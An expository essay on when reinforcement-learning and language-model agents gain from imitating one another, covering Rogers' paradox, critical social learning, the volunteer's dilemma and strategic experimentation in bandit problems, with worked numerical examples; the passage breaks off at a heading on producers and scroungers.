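# When Learning AI Agents Have Reason to Imitate One Another

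## The question and the concepts it uses

Social learning is learning from what other agents do, produce or report, whereas individual learning relies on one's own trials. Biologists and economists have studied the trade-off between the two for decades, mostly in animals and people, and software agents now face it too. One agent may use a great deal of computation to find a good way to do a task, and a second agent running beside it can either repeat that search or copy the result. Imitation is social learning in which one agent reproduces another's behaviour or procedure. The agent it copies is called the demonstrator, whether or not that agent intends to teach.

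*Imitative Reinforcement Learning as an AGI Approach*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for building AI around imitation. It conjectures that babies find it rewarding to talk back to adults long before speech is useful to them, and that a stronger reward for imitation, rather than a greater ability to discover things, may explain most of the human advantage over chimpanzees. A commenter asked for a citation for the chimpanzee comparison. A computer that is to use human knowledge has an obvious reason to imitate, because it would otherwise have to rediscover everything. Even if it has to start from scratch, or works in an environment unlike ours, running many agents that learn from each other may still help. The post expects processing power to grow through parallelism, since it holds that circuits cannot get any denser but can get almost arbitrarily cheap. It adds that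 where switching between tasks adds a lot of overhead, many slow agents that collaborate can be more efficient than one fast agent.

The post's claim about human knowledge has held up. It said that machine learning lagged badly in natural language, which humans learn by imitation. Developers have since trained language models to predict the next word of human text, which *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) calls arguably a form of imitative learning. This takes far more text than a person needs. GPT-3, an early large language model, trained on over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, grant that imitating humans reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that imitation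 alone probably cannot go beyond that level in many important fields. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. The harder half of the post therefore concerns agents that can copy only each other.

One commenter on the post questions the whole idea. They suggest that imitation is mostly a way for humans to download software from one another, and ask why AIs would need it when they could copy software directly. This objection has force where one agent can read and run another's software, but much less where it can only observe the other's behaviour.

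Much of this exchange depends on what "incentivized" and "imitate" mean, but the post never defines "incentivized", and both the post and the reply use "imitate" to mean several different things.

### Reward, policy and exploration

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it turns observations into actions is its policy, written π, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as

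$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Other agents do not appear in the formula. In these experiments an expert's success adds nothing to a novice's total, so a novice has a reason to copy only if copying raises its own sum. The change in policy need not be a change in the weights of a neural network. Silver and Sutton also count an agent that adapts to feedback in its context, as a language model can do while its weights stay fixed.

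The simplest setting for studying this question is the bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines. Each "arm" has an average payoff that the agent can learn only by pulling it. The agent exploits when it pulls the best arm known so far and explores when it pulls an arm of unknown value, forgoing the payoff from the best known arm. A standard way to balance the two is the upper confidence bound rule. The agent adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, then pulls the arm with the highest total.

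Adding other players turns the bandit into a test of social learning. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, gave ten agents the same 25 arms for 100 rounds and let each one choose to see a peer's last pull and payoff. One of their hand-written policies applies the upper confidence bound rule twice, first to choose a source (itself or one of its peers) and then to choose an arm. Agents using this policy each earned about 26 more units of reward over the run than agents using the same rule without peers, or about a quarter of a unit per round. The peers' choices therefore held useful information, at least for a policy designed to use it.

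### Copying the action and copying the result

Suppose one coding agent gets a failing program to run by editing a particular line. A second agent that makes the same edit is imitating the first. If it learns from the first only that the program can be made to run, and finds its own way to do it, psychologists call this emulation. *The SocialAI School* (2023) defines imitation as learning the actions in a demonstration and emulation as learning its goal. Hillier and colleagues, following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, instead count reproducing actions and outcomes as emulation, and reserve "true imitation" for a learner that also models the intent behind the act. The definition in *The SocialAI School* is easier to apply to software because it does not require deciding whether a program has grasped an intention.

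How a learner uses a demonstration can matter as much as whether it has one. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching a walled 10-by-10 grid for rewards of 25, 50 or 75, with every fruitless step costing 1. For the first ten of twenty episodes a trained expert moved about in view. Some learners copied at the level of action, by mixing two policies:

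$$\pi=(1-\omega)\,\pi_{\text{alone}}+\omega\,\pi_{\text{social}}$$

Here the social policy always picks the move that brings the learner closest to the expert, and ω sets the weight given to that policy. Other learners copy at the level of value. They keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect from action a in state s, and add a fixed bonus whenever they see the expert take that action in that state. Neither kind of learner tries to infer what the expert knows or wants.

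While the expert was present, every social learner beat the best individual learner. After it left, the learners that had copied values performed as well as before. Those that had copied actions and had no internal model of the grid fell below individual learners of the same type, apparently because they had relied on the expert and had poor estimates for places off its path. Action copiers that built a model kept improving and overtook the value copiers.

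The experimenters built copying into these learners rather than leaving them to choose whether to copy. Developers also make that choice in imitation learning, a large branch of machine learning in which, as Ndousse and colleagues describe it, a developer identifies the task, finds experts and collects their demonstrations. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the developer then trains the agent to map observations to actions as the expert did. Ndousse and colleagues contrast this with social learning, where the agent shares an environment with others who are pursuing their own rewards and must work out for itself whether any of them is worth following. If following one of them brings a low reward, it can learn to stop. Both are social learning in the broad sense, but they differ in whether the developer or the agent chooses to copy. In language-model pretraining, the developer chooses.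 The strongest claim in the forum post, that computers have reason to imitate humans, is thus mostly a claim about what the people who build computers have reason to do.

### What an agent can copy

- Actions: the demonstrator's moves or outputs in given situations (training one model on another's outputs is distillation).
- Results: the end state that the demonstrator reached, which the copier brings about in its own way.
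- Written procedures: texts such as skill files, which a language-model agent reads when it does a task.
- Recorded experience: logs of what an agent observed, did and received as reward.
- Parameters: the numbers inside a neural network, which carry over the whole policy at once, faults included.

An agent can often observe a peer's actions and results just by being nearby, but procedures, logs and parameters are files that someone has to make available. These files also differ in what an agent can do after copying them. A skill file is plain text, so an agent can take a peer's version, rewrite a paragraph and pass it on without changing the underlying model. The objection about copying software directly applies most to parameters and to some extent to skill files.

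### Four meanings of "incentivised"

When someone says that an agent has an incentive to copy, they may mean that copying raises the agent's own reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this sense precise. Let V* be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a given decision problem. An observation X is material if taking it away from the decision-maker lowers that maximum:

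$$V^{*}(\text{without } X) < V^{*}(\text{with } X)$$

If the agent cannot currently see X, then X has "value of information" if it passes the same test once it is added to what the agent sees. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their example, a student's high school affects the quality of the education but gender does not, so the best predictor has an incentive to use the school but not gender. If X is what a peer did in the last round, it fails the test when the peer knows nothing or when the peer's task has no bearing on the agent's own, and the agent then has no incentive to look at it.

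Their test does not penalize observation, but *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) does. In its model, an observer compares, at every step, the expected loss from acting on its own goal now with the expected loss from watching someone else a little longer. The loss from watching includes both the time spent and the loss from the plan the observer will then carry out. The observer watches only while watching has the lower expected loss. An agent could therefore be right to ignore a well-informed peer simply because the information comes too slowly.

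A different claim is that training produces copying. Everitt and colleagues' definitions describe optimal policies, which training may never reach. Ndousse and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learners in most circumstances did not learn from the experts in their environment, although agents with a modified design later gained a good deal by doing so. Ha and Jeong (2022), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, report the opposite. Their agent, trained to maximise overall payoff in a cooperative game, learned without explicit guidance to copy, to favour neighbours who were doing well, and to balance copying against its own search. But they had set out to optimise strategies for social learning, so copying was presumably easy for the agent to find from the start, which may explain part of the disagreement.

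The word can also refer to the population: agents that copy do better on average than agents that cannot. A fair test needs a matched-cost comparison. Jha and colleagues define the social advantage as

$$\Delta J(C)=J(\pi^{\text{soc}};C)-J(\pi^{\text{solo}};C)$$

where each J is the average expected reward of a population once all its members together have spent C tokens. The bill includes the search behind every discovery, charged once, to the agent that made it. Since the solo population has just as many members searching in parallel, a positive difference cannot come from having more hands at work.

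Finally, the operator, who runs the agents and pays for the computing, may gain from copying that only saves money. Jha and colleagues distinguish this from the population's gain by calling social learning efficient when it yields more performance per token, and effective only when it beats independent learners at equal cost.

An invented example shows how these meanings differ. Ten agents play for 100 rounds, and each knows an option that gives a reward of 5 per round. One of them has also found an option that gives 6. Another twenty options are untried, and one of these gives 10 while the rest give nothing. An agent that copies the discovery and stays with it collects 600 instead of 500, so copying raises its own reward. But an agent that worked through the untried options alone would need 10.5 trials on average to find the one that gives 10, and would collect about 905. A population that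 copies the discovery and stops searching therefore collects much less than one in which copying is impossible and every agent searches.

The operator, however, does better with the copiers if each trial of an unknown option causes it a loss of more than about 29 units that the agents' reward does not include. In training, a learner that has never happened to follow the discoverer has not been rewarded for doing so and may never start. The loss in this case comes from giving up the search, not from copying. If one agent searched while the other nine waited at 6 and then copied it, those nine would average about 958, more than the searcher.

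Jha and colleagues saw something similar when language models played their bandit. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a copied arm had a higher average payoff than the best arm the copier had found by itself in 93.2% of comparable pulls. But populations that could observe peers tried far fewer different arms and collected 20.7% less reward over the run than solo populations of the same model. Reward per token fell by about half, a statistically solid drop. The reward shortfall at matched cost was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was measured in only eight simulated environments.

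## When copying pays better than learning alone

Copying can fail to help a population even when every agent does what is best for itself. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) argued against a common assumption among social scientists that if natural selection produced the human capacity for culture, culture must on average make people fitter. He invented a species, the snerdwump, for which this is false.

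Snerdwumps live in an environment that changes from time to time. Some learn for themselves which behaviour suits it now, at some loss of fitness. The others copy a random member of the previous generation. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, so they get fairly recent information without that loss. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment any more, and the information they share becomes outdated until it is worthless. Selection therefore increases the share of copiers until they are only as fit as individual learners. Because an individual learner's fitness doesn't depend on what the others do, the population is then exactly as fit as it was before anyone copied.

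Biologists call this Rogers' paradox. It isn't a contradiction, as Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) point out in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that learning from one another is what made humans so successful. The paper compares it to foraging, where some animals find food and others scrounge from them.

### The model in numbers

Individual learners never make a mistake in Rogers' model, but they can fail in the version below. This version follows *Model 18*, an online modelling tutorial that simplifies the equations in *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007).

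In each round, one behaviour works, and an agent that has it gains 1. An individual learner finds it with probability p and loses c whether or not it succeeds, so it gains p − c on average. A copier loses nothing and adopts the behaviour of a random agent from the previous round. Between rounds, the environment changes with probability u, and when it does, the behaviour that worked before stops working.

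Let x be the share of individual learners and Q the share of all agents that have the working behaviour. A copier succeeds if it happens to pick one of those agents and nothing has changed since, so its chance of success is s = (1−u)Q. The individual learners and the copiers together make up Q = xp + (1−x)s. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for s gives

$$s=\frac{(1-u)\,x\,p}{1-(1-u)(1-x)}$$

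Rogers derived his formula by tracing each copied behaviour back to the individual learner who found it. The behaviour is one round old with probability x, two rounds old with probability x(1−x), and so on. Each extra round gives it another chance to go out of date. Summing over all possible ages gives the same expression. The average age is 1/x rounds, which is why copying works less well as it becomes more common.

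When almost everyone learns alone, x is close to 1 and a copier succeeds with probability (1−u)p. It does better than an individual learner if (1−u)p > p − c, which simplifies to

$$c>up$$

So copying can spread if the cost of finding something out exceeds the success that copiers lose to outdated information. It then spreads until s has fallen to p − c. Solving for the share of individual learners at that point gives

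$$x^{*}=\frac{u\,(p-c)}{(1-u)\,c}$$

Take p = 0.9, c = 0.3 and u = 0.1. The cost of 0.3 is well above up = 0.09, so copying spreads.

| Share learning alone | A copier earns | Agents with the working behaviour | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.81 (the first copier) | 90% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 82% | 0.67 |
| 22% (equilibrium) | 0.60 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 47% | 0.44 |

An individual learner's payoff is 0.6 in every row. The average payoff at the equilibrium is also 0.6. The agents search much less than before, but a third of them now have a behaviour that does not work, and the resulting gain and loss cancel exactly.

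An even split between individual learners and copiers is nearly the best possible population (the exact optimum is 49.7% individual learners), but agents that pursue their own earnings will not stay there. An individual learner in that population earns 0.6 and could earn 0.74 by copying, so individual learners switch until copying earns no more than learning alone. No agent then has a reason to switch back. If one copier at this equilibrium permanently takes up learning alone, its own earnings stay at 0.6, while its discoveries spread to copiers, and to copiers of those copiers, adding about 0.7 per round to the other agents' combined earnings.

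If copying had a small cost, removing it would add copiers but leave average earnings at p − c. When the environment changes more often, more agents have the working behaviour. If u doubles to 0.2, half the agents learn alone at the equilibrium and 75% of all agents have the working behaviour, up from 67%, but they still earn 0.6 on average. Rogers also found, in his own version of the model, that behaviour fits the environment better when the rate of change is higher. Average earnings at the equilibrium rise only if individual learning becomes better or less costly, because they depend only on p and c.

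The population can also end up worse off than it started. Rendell and colleagues put 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid, one to a cell, where they could copy only their eight neighbours and place offspring only in neighbouring cells. Over a wide range of penalties for searching, copiers took over almost completely and average fitness fell below that of a population of individual learners. Copiers at the edge of a patch of individual learners did better than the learners, so they kept advancing into the patch. Fitness was low deep inside the copiers' territory, but any individual learner that appeared there was soon surrounded by neighbours who had copied it without searching. In a variant where survival depended on fitness, some populations shrank and others died out. Local copying did not have this effect unless offspring also settled nearby.

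### Ways out

The simplest case in which copying does better than learning alone is a task that does not change (u = 0). Discoveries never go out of date, so copiers replace individual learners almost entirely, and in the example everyone ends up earning close to 0.9. Many tasks for software agents are roughly like this. A proof stays valid, and a fix for a given version of a program keeps working.

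Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, simulated agents that had 50 units of time a day to gather resources from sites whose layout never changed. Agents could also spend time learning individually, by altering their own plans at random, or socially, at a gathering where participants pooled their best plans and each left with the best five. By day 1,500, the best plans brought in 48 resources a day in the group that could learn both ways, compared with 45 in the group that could learn only individually and 34 in the group that could not learn at all. But the individual learners reached nearly 47 by day 10,000, so copying mainly helped agents find good plans sooner. The fixed task does not explain all of the advantage, because these agents copied the best plans on offer, whereas Rogers' copiers choose at random. In most runs, the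 agents settled on a plan with one unit of copying and one of individual learning, so they continued to search for new plans.

#### Copy first, then check

Where the task does change, agents can still escape if they do not commit themselves to one way of learning. Enquist and colleagues studied an agent that copies first and learns alone only if the copy proves unsatisfactory. They call this critical social learning. Suppose that everyone in the example does it. A copy works with probability k = (1−u)Q, and an agent whose copy fails then finds the working behaviour with probability p. The share of agents that end up with it is

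$$Q=k+(1-k)\,p=\frac{p}{1-(1-u)(1-p)}$$

which comes to about 0.99. Copies work 89% of the time, so only 11% of agents pay for a search in a given round, and the average agent earns 0.96. An agent that copied and never searched would earn 0.89 in this population, so nobody gains by giving up the search. According to Enquist and colleagues, the strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. It also resists invasion by other strategies unless copying is very unfaithful, the environment highly variable, or copying much costlier than learning alone.

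This large gain depends on an agent being able to tell, at no cost, that a copied behaviour does not work. If checking costs up to about 0.07, every agent still checks. Above that, some agents do better by copying blindly, and average earnings fall as more of them do so. At a cost of 0.24, four fifths of the cost of a search, earnings are back at 0.6 and the paradox has fully returned. For a coding agent that can run a copied fix against existing tests, the cost of checking is probably well below these levels. For an agent that copies a forecast or a research plan, checking may take about as much effort as doing the work again.

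The order of the two steps also matters. An agent that always learns alone first and copies only if that fails ends up with the working behaviour as often as a critical learner, which copies first. But it searches every round, and the deduction for searching leaves it with 0.69 in the example. Rendell and colleagues, who call this strategy conditional social learning, found that it can be the better one where neighbours face different conditions. When all cells in their grid shared one environment, their results for critical learners closely matched those of Enquist and colleagues. When a neighbour's cell matched an agent's own only about 44% of the time, critical learners dominated only where the deduction for individual learning was large. Their copying failed more often, so they more often incurred that deduction on top of the small one for copying in these runs. Software agents would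 be in a similar position if they worked on different tasks and could not easily tell which peers had tasks like their own.

#### Copying that improves the search

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two of the main theorists of cultural evolution, took up Rogers' result in 1995. They argued that saving the effort of individual learning is not enough for copying to raise average fitness, but that it does so if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* describes one way this can happen. Occasionally someone gets accurate information with little effort, as when Charles Goodyear spilled rubber on a hot stove, but most people never get such a cue. An animal that cannot copy has to learn from whatever it meets, whereas one that can copy is able to learn alone when that is easy and rely on others when it is not.

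To test this, suppose a search costs 0.1 in half of all cases and 0.5 in the rest, and each agent sees its own cost in advance. The average cost is still 0.3, so a population that cannot copy still earns 0.6. If agents search when their cost is low and copy when it is high, half of them search in any round and the average payoff rises to 0.77. No agent gains by switching, because an agent with a low cost expects 0.8 from searching and 0.74 from copying, while one with a high cost expects 0.4 from searching and 0.74 from copying. The differences in cost make the half-and-half split stable, which it was not in the earlier example.

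Copying can also give an agent a better place to start its own search. Boyd and Richerson had shown in earlier work that average fitness rises when copiers can improve what they copy, so that improvements accumulate. Suppose that starting from a peer's behaviour halves the cost of a search to 0.15. Individual learning then earns 0.75, and the population average settles at the same value, with about 56% of agents searching. The whole gain comes from agents that search after copying, since those that only copy still add nothing to the average. A language-model agent would therefore contribute to the gain by revising a copied skill file after trying it out, but not by only running the file.

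### Adding an AI system that copies everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when a population can copy an AI system that learned from that same population. They simulated 1,000 agents, representing people, in a world where the best behaviour changes with probability 0.01 at each step. Individual learning succeeds with probability 0.66, or 0.627 after a 5% penalty for learning alone. An agent with the right behaviour survives each step with probability 0.93, and any other agent with probability 0.85. When every agent learns alone, their measure of success settles at 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93).

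They then added the AI system. At the end of every step, it took on the average success rate of the whole population, and anyone could learn from it without penalty. Success stayed at 0.58, even when they made learning from other people less reliable or gave it a higher penalty by comparison. This is expected under Rogers' model, because copying a system that matches the population average is about as likely to succeed as copying a random member. Such a system makes copying more convenient but adds no information that the population didn't already have.

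Collins and colleagues went on to try several remedies:

- Blocking access to the AI system whenever learning alone had the higher expected value. Agents relied on the system much less, but long-run success did not change. At the equilibrium the two ways of learning are equally good anyway, so a rule that picks the better one has little to work with.
- Critical social learning, where an agent sees the AI system's answer and learns alone if the answer fails. This raised success at each of the three rates of change they tried (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), though by less when the world changed very fast.
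- Varying how often the AI system updated. Beyond a certain frequency more updates made little difference. Too few did harm, and more of it in a fast-changing world.
- Letting the AI system learn from the world directly. If it did this cheaply and well, the whole population gained substantially, whether or not people checked its answers. If it often drew wrong conclusions and searched cheaply enough to do so all the time, it dragged down a population that did not check.

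The last of these is the most relevant to AI agents, because the shared system makes its own discoveries instead of passing on those of others. The AI system also becomes an individual learner that everyone copies at once, so its mistakes reach every agent that does not check them.

In a further set of runs, using the AI system made people worse at learning alone. Each time an agent learned from it, the agent's chance of learning successfully alone shrank by a tenth, so seven uses cut that chance by more than half. When they could copy only the AI, a population of critical learners ended up below the level it reached without this effect. When agents could also copy other people, at a larger penalty, they gradually switched to doing so and success remained high. Collins and colleagues modelled human skills. Whether anything similar happens to software agents would depend on whether copying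 replaces training they would otherwise have had.

#### An orchestrator that assigns the learners

The half-and-half population fails only because nobody holds agents to that split, so an obvious remedy is to have somebody assign agents their way of learning. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, claim that this resolves the paradox. They extended the simulation of Collins and colleagues to include agents of differing ability and three AI systems. One system mirrored the agents that had just learned socially, another mirrored those that had just learned alone, and the third mirrored the whole population. When agents learned without direction, success settled at 0.578. Bhatt and colleagues then added an orchestrator, a program that tracked the expected performance of every agent and every way of learning and told each agent at each step how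 to learn and from whom. Agents could copy only peers within five places of their own, and one of the AI systems was always out of reach. Success rose to 0.926.

Assigning the right number of searchers cannot account for much of the improvement. In the worked example, an orchestrator that fixed the share of individual learners and left copying random would raise the payoff from 0.6 to 0.67 at best. If the survival odds were those of the earlier simulation, 0.926 is almost the maximum of 0.93, so nearly every agent must have had the right behaviour at nearly every step. Agents would have to search immediately after each change and at other times copy someone known to be right. The orchestrator therefore supplies knowledge of whose behaviour is up to date, which Rogers' copiers lack. The paradox was never much of a problem for an operator that already has this knowledge because it logs every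 agent's results. Bhatt and colleagues do not describe deducting anything from the payoff for the tracking in this simulation, and they call their simulations coarse.

More generally, they find that orchestration helps only if agents differ in performance or cost. This fits the selective search example above, where differences in cost made a division of labour worthwhile.

### What the models leave out

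Rogers himself listed four omissions from his model. Two are the ways out just described: his agents do not improve what they copy, and they do not choose how to learn based on the information they have. His copiers also favour neither successful individuals nor useful behaviours. Software agents could often be more selective with little effort, since a log can record when a behaviour was last tried and what reward it brought. A later computer tournament of social-learning strategies examined how much such selectivity helps.

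In the worked example, a behaviour either works or fails. An agent that has the working behaviour can't improve on it until the environment changes, so copying can do harm only by spreading outdated information. When a copied option can be up to date but mediocre, as in the earlier example of the ten agents, copying can keep agents from finding a better one even if the task never changes. This problem did not hold back the copiers in Marriott and Chebib's fixed task.

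The agents in these models don't plan ahead. Selection, or a similar process, shifts them towards whichever way of learning has been working better. An agent that expected others to search could deliberately wait for their results, and this strategic free riding can reduce search further.

Rogers also assumed that the benefit of a behaviour does not depend on how many others have adopted it. He thought this reasonable for farming or foraging techniques but unlikely to hold for social behaviour, for which he called the model a poor guide. The assumption suits a coding agent's fix, which works just as well after peers copy it, but not a trading agent's strategy, because peers who copy it may compete away the profit that made it worth copying.

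## Who pays for discoveries that others can copy

If agents that can foresee one another's choices all leave the search to their peers, there is nothing to copy.

Suppose a discovery is worth v to each of N agents, and any agent that explores is certain to make it. Exploring lowers an agent's payoff by k, which is less than v. The agents decide whether to explore at the same time, without consulting one another, and afterwards anyone can copy the discovery without any loss. An agent with no peers would explore and gain v − k. An agent with peers would rather one of them explored. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed games like this, in which one volunteer is enough to provide something for everyone.

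If the agents are identical and nothing marks one of them out as the explorer, the natural prediction is a symmetric equilibrium, where each explores with the same probability q and none can gain by changing its own behaviour. Exploring brings v − k for certain. Holding back brings v unless the other N − 1 agents all hold back too. For an agent to be willing to randomise, the two must be equal:

$$v-k=v\left[1-(1-q)^{N-1}\right]$$

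This gives (1−q)^(N−1) = k/v, so the probability that nobody explores is

$$(1-q)^{N}=\left(\frac{k}{v}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

With k = 6 and v = 10, a lone agent always makes the discovery. Two agents each explore with probability 0.4, so the probability that neither makes the discovery is 0.36. With ten agents, each explores with probability about 0.055, and the probability that none makes the discovery rises to 0.57. As in Rogers' paradox, free copying leaves the agents no better off, since each agent's expected payoff is 4 in a group of any size, the same as it would get alone.

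The game also has equilibria in which one agent explores and the rest copy. The explorer gets 4, when it would get 0 if it didn't explore either, and each copier gets 10, which is more than the 4 it would get by exploring too. Ten agents then earn 94 between them instead of 40, so they only need a way to settle who explores. The problem is harder if k is larger than v. At k = 15, no agent would explore even if it knew that nobody else would, and the ten would give up a discovery worth 100 to them together unless somebody compensated the explorer.

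People don't behave exactly as the symmetric equilibrium predicts. In laboratory experiments, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017, *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. They explain this by assuming some randomness in people's choices. Kopányi-Peuker (2018, *Yes, I'll do it*) had people play only once, in groups of 3 to about 100, and found that volunteering neither rose nor fell consistently with group size.

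In a large group, a little random exploration makes discovery much more likely. With 100 agents and the payoffs above, each agent explores about 0.5% of the time in equilibrium, and no one makes the discovery 60% of the time. If each agent instead explored by accident 5% of the time, the group would miss the discovery less than 1% of the time. Many reinforcement learners take random actions by design, so 0.57 is probably a poor forecast for them. It is a better guide to agents that reason carefully about what their peers will do.

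### Exploring step by step

In most tasks an agent can explore a little, look at the results and decide whether to go on. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied a bandit problem in which each player also learns from the others' pulls, which makes information a public good. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solved a simpler version exactly.

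Each agent in the simpler version divides its time between a safe option that pays s per period and a risky one that is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good risky option pays lump sums at random moments, at an average rate of λ, and brings in an average of g per period, which is more than s, while a bad one never pays. All agents see all actions and outcomes, so they share a belief p, the probability that the risky option is good. This belief falls while nobody has a success. The first success proves that the option is good, so everyone adopts it.

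An agent that cared only about the present would stop exploring at p = s/g. A more patient one goes on for longer, because a success would also improve its later choices. A team of N agents that maximises its joint payoff stops at

$$p^{*}_{N}=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s},\qquad \mu=\frac{r}{\lambda}$$

where r is the rate at which the agents discount the future. Setting N = 1 gives the stopping belief of a lone agent. Larger teams stop later because what one member learns is useful to all of them.

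With s = 1, g = 2 and r = λ, a short-sighted agent stops at a belief of 1/2, a lone patient agent at 1/3 and a team of ten at 1/12. Ten agents who each pursue their own payoff stop at 1/3, the same belief as a lone patient agent. Keller and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of agents in the symmetric equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current belief.

The stopping belief also determines how often the agents abandon an option that was good. As they explore without success, the odds that the option is good shrink by the same factor as the chance that a good option would have stayed silent for so long. Going from even odds to a belief of 1/3 halves the odds, so half of all good options go undiscovered. Going to 1/12 means odds of 1 to 11, so the team misses only one good option in eleven. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the formulas give these results:

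| | Stops at | Good options missed | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1/3 | 50% | 1.13 |
| Ten agents, each for itself | 1/3 | 50% | 1.15 |
| Ten agents as a team | 1/12 | 9% | 1.36 |

An agent that never explored would earn 1, so nine peers whose results are fully visible add only about 0.03 to an agent's earnings, when they could add 0.23.

The ten agents also experiment slowly. At a belief of 0.4, a lone agent would spend all its time on the risky option. Two agents together spend the equivalent of 27% of one agent's time on it, and ten together spend 15%. They approach the belief at which they stop experimenting ever more slowly, because each has less and less reason to be the one who tries the risky option.

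#### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris identified an opposing incentive, which they call the encouragement effect. If an agent explores more now and the results are good, its peers become more optimistic and explore more later, and the agent can learn from what they find. This prospect can lead it to keep exploring when a lone agent with the same beliefs would have given up.

The encouragement effect requires that exploring now makes later exploration by peers more likely, and that this later exploration is useful to the agent that went first. Keller and colleagues explain that these conditions cannot both hold in the exponential model, because an agent can raise its peers' interest only by having a success, and after one success it already knows everything it needs to know. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) studies a risky option that occasionally pays out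 even when it is bad, so a single success does not prove that the option is good. The encouragement effect then appears in every equilibrium where behaviour depends only on the current belief, although free riding still keeps exploration too low.

For software agents, the effect should be weak when one test is enough to confirm a discovery, such as a fix that makes a failing program run. It should be stronger when results are noisy. For example, an agent that finds a promising prompt on a small benchmark still benefits when its peers try the prompt on other examples.

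#### Taking turns

In the one-shot game, the agents could settle on a single permanent explorer. Keller and colleagues show that two identical agents must instead swap roles at least once within the range of beliefs at which only one of them explores. If one agent explored throughout that range, the free rider would expect a higher future payoff than the explorer. At the upper end of the range, the free rider would therefore want to explore regardless of what the other did, and the other would then prefer to stop.

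Taking turns can speed up exploration, particularly if the agents share the burden fairly. But if they swap only a limited number of times, they still stop at 1/3, because the last agent to explore knows that nobody will follow and so stops where a lone agent would. If they swap infinitely often, with each turn shorter than the one before, no agent is ever last. The total amount of exploration can then come close to what a team would do, though it still takes too long.

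All of this assumes that agents react only to the current belief. In *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady also let strategies depend on past behaviour. They found that fully efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs include a continuously fluctuating random part, as they do in Bolton and Harris's model. If one agent shirks, the others can respond by no longer exploring either. Free riding on this scale is therefore not inevitable among agents that log one another's actions and can respond to them.

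Agents that differ can also divide exploration more easily. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) gave two players safe options of different value. If the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player explores until the belief falls to its own cut-off, and the player with the better safe option explores less. They suggest that this is why innovations often come from startups rather than market leaders. In the numerical case above, a lone agent would stop at a belief of 0.6 instead of 1/3 if its safe option were worth 1.5 instead of 1. So among software agents, those with poor procedures may do most of the exploring.

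### When behaviour gives the discovery away

Others can free ride on an explorer even if it publishes nothing. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) makes this point about financial markets. A trader who pays for research and finds that a share is too cheap will buy it, which raises the price. If prices revealed everything that such traders know, anyone could get their information for free, and those who had paid for it would earn nothing from it. Nobody would then pay for research, so prices would no longer contain any information, and research would be worth paying for again. So a market with costly information cannot settle at fully revealing prices. Grossman and Stiglitz's model instead settles at what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices reveal only part of what informed traders know and these traders recover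 their costs by trading on the rest.

A bandit player's choices can be just as revealing. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always pulling the best arm. A good learner on its own can never stop checking the other arms altogether, so its regret keeps growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, about doubling between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, proved that an agent that observes such a learner can keep its own regret below a fixed limit forever.

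If the peer uses the upper confidence bound rule, the free rider doesn't need to see any rewards. It always pulls the arm its peer has pulled most often. This can fail if the peer sometimes plays a bad arm for a long time. A free rider that also sees the peer's rewards avoids this problem, because it can estimate each arm's payoff and run any missing trials itself.

Free riding is harder when agents want different things. Jung and colleagues give each agent a "context", a list of weights for the features of an option. One diner might care most about a restaurant's noise, for example, and another about its decor. A free rider whose weights are a suitable combination of its peers' weights can still work out what it needs from their results. But if it doesn't know their weights or can't see their rewards, it may have to explore about as much as it would alone. These results also assume that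 the agent being watched doesn't take that into account. If every agent copied the most popular option, the first few choices would determine all the later ones.

#### Producers and scroungers

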